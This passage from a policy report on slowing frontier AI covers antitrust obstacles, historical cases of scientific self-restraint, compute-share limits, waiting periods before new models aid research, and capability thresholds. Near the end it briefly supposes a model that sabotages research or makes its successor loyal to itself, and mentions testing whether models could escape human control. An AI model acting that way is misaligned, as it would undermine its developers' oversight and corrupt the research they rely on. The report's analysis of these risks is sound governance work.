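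Other critics suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established labs from newcomers who can't afford to comply with the rules. It also says the proposed evaluators are not independent enough, noting that METR gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. Incumbents might well profit from a slowdown. In Gan's model, that benefit is part of the purpose of a common rule, which raises the labs' joint payoff by ending a contest that harms them all. Whether the public also gains depends on how dangerous the race is, which can't be determined from the companies' motives.

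### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, which has banned agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from an American law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Private plaintiffs who win such cases are owed three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst violations.

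Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and labs that agreed to slow down would have to argue something close to that. The Justice Department has also brought a case about slowing research. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled.

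Antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture or standard-setting project against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Holland & Knight thinks this gives pacing agreements only partial protection. Labs could probably use the act to develop a common safety test, but it is a much worse fit for a promise to do less research, because Congress wrote it to encourage joint research. Gan suggests that regulators distinguish agreements on research pace from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

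A lab that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust law. The legal risk begins when it promises to slow down only if its rivals do too, which is the kind of promise an assurance game requires. Antitrust law therefore hinders the talks between labs that are most likely to help.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits. The Justice Department could say that it does not intend to sue, but this would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could protect the labs fully. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. He would first have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, but Trump answered Amodei's essay by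 saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

With an antitrust exemption, labs could compare internal models, agree on what would trigger a slowdown and tell one another when they had reached it. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, that might be enough to move them from racing to restraint. It would not be enough in Gan's model, where each lab still gains by breaking the agreement, and the agreement would not bind a company that refused to join. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulating every American frontier lab the most effective method because it covers unwilling companies too. Such a law would not require an antitrust exemption, because obeying a statutory limit is not collusion, and competitors are already allowed to lobby Congress together for one.

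## When have earlier scientists defied or obeyed their overseers?

Scientists in other fields have faced the same problem as the AI labs, in which each group will hold back only if it expects the others to do the same. In the five cases below, someone asked researchers to delay, hide or give up work they were able to do. Restraint mostly held for recombinant DNA and bird flu, but failed for cryptography and gene-edited babies. It failed for nuclear fission in 1939 and succeeded a year later.

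### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

At the start of 1939, Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, asked his fellow physicists to keep their uranium results out of the journals. No government had told them what to do with those results. Szilard wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their findings privately. If a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron when it split, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one.

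Most physicists wanted to publish. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, who led the experiments at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal not to publish with "Nuts!" Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority decision.

Szilard could only persuade people, but his scheme let them keep quiet without losing credit for a discovery. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date and delay printing. By early April, he and his friends had won over leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work, went along.

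Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart found more reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared that rivals would publish first and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. The French had also read a mistaken press report that Americans had announced the key result. As far as they knew, only two refugees with little standing at Columbia were pressing them to keep quiet.

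Joliot gave his own explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April 1939. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. In 2026, Hassabis attached much the same condition to a pause in AI.

The attempt had lasted about three weeks. On 22 April, the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Weart reports that the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible and led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

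Szilard tried again after war broke out. In April 1940, an American admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would hold back sensitive papers, circulate them to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. France was collapsing, and the editors agreed. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without legal authority.

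The secrecy mattered because physicists at Columbia had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured this absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. If Fermi had published, he might have corrected their mistake. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that foreign journals no longer mentioned fission and inferred that foreign scientists were working on it in secret. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to a letter in Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*.

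The physicists censored themselves for almost six years. The editor of the *Physical Review* sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024). That summer, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which replaced this voluntary censorship with secrecy required by law.

The physicists had restricted publication, but not research. Szilard wanted the United States to work faster, and in early 1940 he used the prospect of publishing a paper on reactors to get the government's attention. The secrecy slowed Germany while the Americans worked as fast as they could.

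### Recombinant DNA, 1974–79

By 1973, biologists could splice DNA from one species into another. They often put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. No overseer had asked them to pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, later took an interest, and eventually Congress and local councils did too. These overseers wanted the research to continue under rules that the public could trust, although some local politicians wanted to ban it.

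Paul Berg and ten colleagues wanted to join DNA from different organisms but feared they might create a new disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments.

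The letter's only force was the reputation of its signatories, but it proposed an international meeting early the next year as a way out of the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists all observed the moratorium, though many protested.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most work should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For the riskiest permitted work, researchers would need airlocks, showers on exit and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They would still put off some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous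 microbes.

Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, recalled that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). That June, the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*). The guidelines were not law, but federal agencies could enforce them on any researcher who took federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They did not bind private companies.

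The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further in July 1976, when its council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. A board of citizens then heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that the research could proceed safely under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The Economist's *One city’s concern* reported that the review delayed research by seven months in all.

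The council enacted nearly all the board's advice in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. It set a fine of only $200 a day, but it let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules, and it banned the most hazardous experiments. This is one of the few cases in which ordinary citizens examined a line of research and a legislature made their conclusions law.

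Congress considered twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson wrote that within six months the NIH guidelines clearly needed changes. But they contained no procedure for revision, so researchers waited until January 1979 for looser ones, even as evidence grew that the work was safe.

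The original pause held for about seven months, and the guidelines that followed held for decades, though they gradually weakened. Commercial competition had already tested them by 1977. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the clones, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1978, a Harvard team in the same race flew to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down because it had no suitable one at home. The start-up Genentech won the race by making its insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strictest rules.

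### Public cryptography, 1976–2000

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it wanted to keep strong codes away from other countries. University researchers wanted to publish their work on codes, and software companies later wanted to sell products based on it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line anyone could tap.

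The government could pressure cryptographers in several ways. Export law classed encryption as a weapon, patent officials could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and federal agencies funded many of the researchers. In July 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members might break export law by presenting their work at international meetings. Stanford's lawyers told Hellman that the university would defend him. At a conference that October, he presented papers on behalf of two students because a prosecution would have hurt their careers more than his.

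The government's other methods were no more successful. In 1978, it imposed a secrecy order on a computer scientist's patent application, then withdrew the order within months after an outcry. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication but were free to ignore its advice. When the agency objected to a Xerox researcher's paper in 1989, the company withheld the paper, but a copy reached an activist who posted it online. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free encryption software that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

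The attempt to control publication almost entirely failed. The export rules worked better, because companies had more to lose than professors did. For much of the 1990s, American firms sold foreigners products with weakened encryption, many with keys of only 40 bits. In 1995, a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days on borrowed computers. Foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption, and American companies lobbied hard against the rules. In a case brought by a graduate student, judges found that source code could be protected speech. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in January 2000.

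British intelligence had worked out a form of public-key encryption by 1973 and told nobody outside government. American academics still discovered it independently within about four years.

### Bird flu, 2011–17

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The US government's biosecurity advisers wanted the two teams to publish without the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers wanted to publish in full and continue the research, because knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.

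At first, the overseers could only advise. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause to allow time for debate. The pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the advisers reversed their position after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

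In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House went further and stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause. The NIH identified 21 affected projects and later let ten resume. Because the NIH also paid for work in Rotterdam, the funding decision affected a laboratory that Congress could not regulate.

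The funding pause held for just over three years. The government ended it in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposed project. The pause did not cover private or foreign money, but few sponsors other than governments had reason to pay for such work.

### Gene-edited babies, 2018

Overseers broadly agreed that scientists should not yet edit embryos that would become children. China banned implanting research embryos in 2003, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. Most researchers agreed, though many wanted to keep studying embryos in the laboratory.

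He Jiankui wanted to be first. Neither the guidelines nor the summit gave anyone a practical way to stop him, because CRISPR, his main tool, was cheap and he needed only a small team and access to a fertility clinic. Provincial investigators later found that he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some objected in private, but none alerted the public.

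The norm had held for six years after CRISPR's invention as an editing tool. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The response may have deterred others. When a Russian biologist announced in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not proceed. But by 2025, American start-ups were raising private money to study embryo editing, so people with more resources than He had may soon test the norm.

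### What made restraint hold?

| Case | Cost of entry | Public money | Visibility | Commercial reward | Countries involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Low for early experiments, enormous for a bomb | Little in 1939, nearly all later | High until journals stopped publishing | Distant | At least five | Pact failed in weeks; censorship held for almost six years |
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate | Most research | High in universities, lower in companies | Small in 1974, growing from 1976 | More than a dozen | Pause held for seven months; rules held for decades |
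| Cryptography | Very low | Some grants | Papers and software easy to see and to copy | Large by the 1990s | Many | Publication unstoppable; export limits lasted until 2000 |
| Bird flu | High; secure laboratories | Nearly all | High; grants and papers | Small | Few | One-year pause, then three years without funding |
| Gene-edited babies | Low | Avoided | Hidden until after the birth | Uncertain | Many | Norm broken after six years |
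| Frontier AI | Billions of dollars | Little | Releases visible, most training hidden | Very large | Mainly the United States and China | Company pauses only |

Reliance on public money best distinguishes the scientists who obeyed their overseers from those who defied them. The NIH could enforce its rules on DNA and bird flu because most researchers needed its grants. Hellman had a university willing to defend him, Zimmermann gave his software away, and He Jiankui raised his own funds. In the case of fission, journals could act as gatekeepers because physicists who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish in them. In every case where oversight worked, researchers needed something that an overseer or a committee of their peers could withhold.

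The number of countries involved matters less than one might expect. Recombinant DNA researchers in more than a dozen countries held back, partly because they shared conferences, journals and a fear of causing an epidemic. In 1939, Joliot's laboratory alone broke a pact among four countries not to publish, because its members thought that their rivals would publish and that staying silent would cost them money.

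The restraints that succeeded were also narrow. Under the 1974 letter, biologists deferred two types of experiment but could work on almost everything else. Breit let physicists continue their research and promised them eventual credit. The NSA, by contrast, asked researchers not to publish and companies to give up sales, and had little to offer in return.

Like the fields in the successful cases, frontier AI is expensive to enter. Few organisations can afford to compete, and those that do depend on others for chips and power. Leading researchers have also asked for restraint, as Berg and his colleagues did. Data centres are easier to find than embryos in a fertility clinic, although an outside observer can't tell what the chips are doing.

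In other respects AI looks more like cryptography. The labs are privately funded, sell a product that customers want, and don't need a journal's approval to make progress. Much of what they learn can spread as text or code, and a stolen model would be as easy to copy as PGP was. The labs also have competitors in a country beyond the reach of American law. The insulin race is a warning, because scientists pursuing a commercial prize were looking for ways around the rules within three years of the moratorium.

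AI therefore has no equivalent of the NIH. Chips are the closest substitute for its grants because labs need them, but a chipmaker makes money by selling as many as possible, whereas a public funder loses nothing by refusing a grant.

Voluntary promises may still be useful for a few months. Biologists kept theirs long enough to organise Asilomar, and flu researchers extended their 60-day pause to a year. The self-governing scientists Polanyi described could evidently coordinate on caution as well as discovery. But Fredrickson found that the biologists' agreements were fading about a year after Asilomar, before any disaster had happened or any large profit had tempted them. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 were shorter, and most had no published condition for ending them, whereas Berg's letter at least included an attempt at one.

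### Was restraint easy because little was at stake?

A sceptic could say that people remember Asilomar fondly because the danger turned out to be minor. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of recombinant DNA research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic pathogens. On this view, scientists can hold back when little is at stake, but the precedent is worthless for a technology that could transform the economy or kill millions of people.

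In 1974 the biologists thought an epidemic was possible and accepted that they might lose good experiments to avoid one. Evidence that they had been too cautious came later, so it cannot explain why they stopped. Experts still disagree about how dangerous the bird-flu experiments were, but the funding pause held for three years. Breit's censorship held throughout the war, even though the stakes in fission proved as large as any in the history of science.

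The failures also don't fit the objection that restraint fails mainly when the danger is great. Cryptographers ignored the NSA's warnings, but the spread of strong encryption did not cause a major disaster. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, the third born in 2019, but it did not threaten the public at large.

But the sceptic is right about the rewards, since none of the five groups gave up a large one within its reach for long. The physicists kept quiet about fission while they helped to build the bomb, and flu researchers had few customers to lose. Biologists stopped before anyone had made money from recombinant DNA and became less patient once they were close to producing insulin. The precedents suggest that fear of a catastrophe can make researchers pause, even when the evidence is thin. They give much less reason to think companies would stay paused while their rivals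 earned billions, unless someone could withhold what the companies need to continue.

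## Could limits on compute and AI-run research set the pace?

A government could slow AI labs without taking away their chips by restricting how labs use them. Lifland and colleagues propose three such rules: a temporary stop on capability research, minimum shares of compute for other uses, and a delay before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a shorter delay, and Anthropic plans to try an even shorter one.

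### A temporary stop

Under the temporary ban described earlier, labs could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. They could not improve even their unreleased models.

If the penalties were harsh enough, the government might be able to rely on whistleblowers. Lifland and colleagues would prefer auditors with extensive access, who could check whether work a lab reports as customer service really is customer service. The auditors' job would be fairly easy, because any frontier training would break the rule, whatever its purpose.

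A lab would respond by selling as much computing time as it could and preparing for the stop to end. It could generate training data and store it. During the stop, its researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The stop would also deprive safety researchers of chips. In Gan's scenario, an ordinary year of safety research would cut the later danger to 36% of what it would have been. He assumes that half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, so a year without dedicated compute would cut the danger to about 60%. Lifland and colleagues would like to reserve some compute for safety even during a stop, but the rule would then no longer be simple, because auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

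The group originally proposed the stop as a temporary measure until it had rules for resuming training, but its position has since hardened. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

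Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves some countries out. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that pausing too early stops the labs when safety researchers have little to gain from the extra time, and keeps everyone from learning when the critical period will come. He prefers limits that a government can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time. He also proposes a hard cap on research compute, with a progressive tax on compute use below the cap.

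### Faster progress after a stop

Labs that keep installing chips during a stop can move faster when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this. First, the stop must end suddenly, or labs must find a way around it. Second, progress must then be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the stop.

Gan's equation shows how strong the effect could be. After a twelve-month stop, a lab in his scenario has four times as many chips and works twice as fast. Suppose the stop begins in month s of a journey that would have taken 18 months. The total amount of research stays the same, so the arrival date T satisfies

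2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12)

Stopping at the start causes the delay of about five months calculated earlier. The lab then covers the whole capability scale in 11.2 months instead of 18.

If the stop begins in month 15, it delays arrival by more than ten months, to 28.6 months. But a lab at full speed passes the middle of the scale in that same month. The lab would normally take about three months to cover the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. After the stop, it would take about half as long.

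A government could prevent much of this by limiting new chips during the stop or by lifting the limit in stages. The catch-up may also be weaker than in Gan's scenario. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute will grow more slowly because bigger projects take longer to finish and investors will want returns before they commit more. Even a fast catch-up may be safer than no stop at all if researchers used the year well.

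### Minimum shares of compute

The second rule lets capability research continue on a small fraction of a lab's chips. In Lifland and colleagues' example, a lab must spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, though it may donate the safety compute to nonprofits instead. That leaves up to 5% for capability research. The government would track how fast models improved, using something like the Epoch index and private tests, and adjust the shares if necessary.

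Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean, have since published a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It would limit capability research directly, for example to 15% of compute, and move the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. In the paper's illustration, a lab without a limit spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers.

To show that it complied, a lab would log every job on its chips in a database. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, each entry would record the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and details such as the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. The lab would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version would not withstand a lab determined to cheat. With extra checks, they think auditors could limit the error to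 about 6%.

The rule limits capability research to a share of a lab's compute, so a lab that doubled its chips could also double that research. This would give it a reason to build more data centres, and the extra customers would help to pay for them.

### What would a 5% share do?

Gan's equation, introduced earlier, gives an estimate of the delay. His reference lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research and reaches the end of the scale in 18 months. If the rule leaves only x%, the new arrival date T satisfies

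2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

With x = 5, the steps are:

- The research share falls tenfold, and √10 = 3.162. With the same chips and the same models, research goes about a third as fast.
- 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.828.
- The right side is therefore 1 + 3.162 × 1.828 = 6.782.
- T = 12 × log₂(6.782) = 33.1 months.

The calculation is this reference's own, not Gan's. It assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that the rule starts when AI can automate coding, roughly the point by which Lifland and colleagues are confident strict limits would be worthwhile.

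A tenfold cut adds only 15 months because the stock of chips keeps growing. After about 20 months, 5% of the lab's compute equals 50% of what it had at the start. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, long-run progress depends on how fast compute grows, and a fixed share does not change that rate. If compute doubled only once a year and getting there at full speed still took 18 months, getting there with the 5% share would take nearly 40 months.

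Other researchers expect a cut in compute to have a bigger effect than Gan does. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Its definition of research compute includes the chips that run AI researchers, so the cut would leave a lab with fewer of those researchers as well as fewer experiments. If a tenfold cut slows research sixfold, the elasticity in Gan's equation is about 0.78 instead of 0.5, and arrival comes after 36 months. This is only three months later than before, because the lab also gains more from each new chip when the elasticity is higher.

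Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research would accidentally advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. This raises the effective share to 10%, and arrival comes sooner, at 28.2 months. A 15% cap gives 25.4 months, a delay of about seven months. Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year for a 15% cap that begins in January 2027, but they use a different model, and the lab in their illustration starts with more compute in capability research. They think even a year is not enough and would use it to prepare something more durable.

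At a 5% share, the rule also adds about 14 months to the first half of the capability scale but only about one to the more dangerous second half. A lab reaches the middle of the scale after 29.2 months, compared with 15.1 at full speed, and needs another 4.0 months for the second half, compared with 2.9. A regulator could correct this imbalance by tightening the limit as models improved.

### Telling safety research from capability research

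A lab has an incentive to call its work safety research if that gives it more compute. The label will often be partly true. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities research, and think that a regulator who knows less than the lab would struggle to separate the two.

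They would therefore require labs to publish their safety research instead of asking auditors to classify it. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the lab had published what it should.

The drawback is that a lab would keep its best code and newest methods out of any experiment it had to publish, so it might learn little from the safety research about the models that matter most. Lifland and colleagues would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. They would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if labs misused all of it, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the system worked. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research compute on safety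 in the sample week it disclosed, so 25% of all its compute would be a very large increase.

Alternatively, labs could keep the research private, and auditors could check its purpose and estimate how much it helped the labs' frontier models. This would protect trade secrets and keep the research relevant, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

### Customers who supply research data

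Serving customers can also help a lab build its next model. A lab could train on customers' conversations with its current one. It could also arrange for a friendly company to rent the current model, have it attempt thousands of programming problems, grade the answers and sell the results back. The chips would then produce training data while serving an outside customer, as the rule required.

Lifland and colleagues propose that labs agree not to train on customer data or buy data that AI had generated elsewhere. Larsen and Dean are less strict. Their sample disclosure lists separately how much customer compute produces data that the lab trains on, and appears to count that part towards the limit on capability research. This seems more practical, since labs could keep learning from customers if they gave up some of their own experiments. Auditors would still have to trace where training data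 came from, which is harder than counting chips.

### Work on chips nobody monitors

A lab might also move its research to rented chips abroad or to a partner company. If a lab limited to 5% hid capability research equal to another 5% of its compute, it would arrive after 28.2 months instead of 33.1. An honest mistake of the same size would have the same effect. If the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope for means 6% of all compute, a lab limited to 5% might be using 11% and would arrive after 27.5 months. A very strict limit therefore needs better auditing than a moderate one.

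If the rule applied to companies rather than buildings, a company could not escape it just by moving its data centres abroad. Larsen and Dean want each company to account for all the compute it uses. Auditors could compare its logs with the bills from cloud providers, which would show most rented chips wherever they were. A separate company with its own chips would be harder to catch. As a backstop, felipecalerof's essay proposes capping the compute in any single training run as well as the total.

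Some foreign labs would not be subject to limits on compute or AI-run research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that such limits would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

### A delay before a new model may help

For the third rule, Lifland and colleagues suggest that labs should use an AI model for research and development only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A lab could sell its newest model immediately but would have to build the next one with older models and human researchers.

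In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period, of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, but still allow the routine help that labs have had from AI for years.

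The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will initially wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at developing later ones. Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

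Whether a wait slows a lab depends on what else the lab can do in the meantime. Suppose it needs 120 days to build each new model. For 30 of them it prepares data and hardware, and its newest model is no better at this than the previous one. For the other 90 days, the newest model makes the work r times as fast. A sensible lab will schedule the 30 days of preparation first. If the waiting period W is 30 days or less, the rule costs the lab nothing. If W is longer, the lab carries on with the older model until the wait ends, and the next model is late by

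(W − 30) × (1 − 1/r) days

unless the lab finishes the next model before the wait is over.

| Waiting period | Delay if the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | None |
| 60 days | 10 days | 24 days |
| 90 days | 20 days | 48 days |
| Nine months (270 days) | 45 days | 192 days |

The exception is the 45-day delay in the last row, which is too short because the older model would have to be nine months old. With the older model, the lab needs 30 + 135 = 165 days to build the next model, so it finishes long before it is allowed to use the current one.

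These numbers are invented, but they show why a wait matters more as AI improves. The more each new model improves on the last at research, the more a lab loses by using the old one. Lifland and colleagues think this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon speed up research dramatically, since they would expect labs to lose very little. Compared with minimum shares, the nine-month rule slows labs less at low levels of capability and more at high ones, when the extra time is most valuable.

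It has two further advantages. The public would use a model before it helped with AI research, so outsiders would have time to notice problems. And a model that wanted to sabotage research, or to make its successor loyal to itself, would have to wait before it could try.

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, he predicts delays of about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept the wait throughout. These are medians of wide distributions. His figures for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. In the simple case above, a lab avoids the 14-day wait entirely, so his forecast for Anthropic probably depends on how much useful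 work the company can move into those two weeks. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would still achieve more than Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. In his model, the pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he suspects the true effect is slightly larger.

A lab could weaken the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It might also use a half-trained model for research before the waiting period began. Regulators would have to define carefully what counts as a significant upgrade and when the waiting period starts. Auditors would then have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this, and would like to exempt safety research and testing, but would drop the exemptions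 if labs abused them.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period would require counting chips, because a lab could run its newest model on chips that auditors had never seen. He therefore wants labs to begin reporting their compute now, before anyone agrees on which limit to set.

### Why Amodei prefers thresholds

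Amodei accepts a speed limit on AI-run research but does not propose a cap on research compute. His fifth principle would tie the pace to progress in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security.

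This fits Amodei's view that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers build and test each model. He wants to slow AI "enough for safety to keep up" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A compute cap slows careful and careless labs equally, and keeps slowing a lab after it has improved its safeguards. A threshold would hold back only labs whose safeguards were behind, and would reward them for catching up.

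Lifland and colleagues used to agree with much of this. In the summer, they wrote that a limit on assessed risk would ideally be better than a compute cap, because it would encourage labs to choose safer designs even when these were less efficient. Lifland now lists compute caps among his disagreements with Amodei, and his group has published a post arguing that, for now, pacing should not be based on proof of safety. The group had already warned that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could use a vague judgement of risk to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap would treat all frontier labs equally, and an auditor who found an unreported training run could prove that a lab had broken the rule.

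## Could limits on measured capability or risk set the pace?

A government could limit the results of AI research rather than the compute that goes into it, for example by capping how capable a model may be or how likely it may be to cause a disaster. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits of this kind, and by 4 December they were publicly arguing over how to measure them.

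### An agency that can block training

Amodei's outline for legislation would require tests in addition to each lab's own risk assessments. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, mainly to check whether they could help with biological weapons or hacking, threaten national security, or get out of human control. UA.News reports that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block training as well.

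American drug law shows how such a power might work. A company that wants to try a new drug on people files its evidence with the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. A lab could file its risk assessment on similar terms before a training run. A licence would be stricter, because the lab could not start until the agency approved the run. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability.

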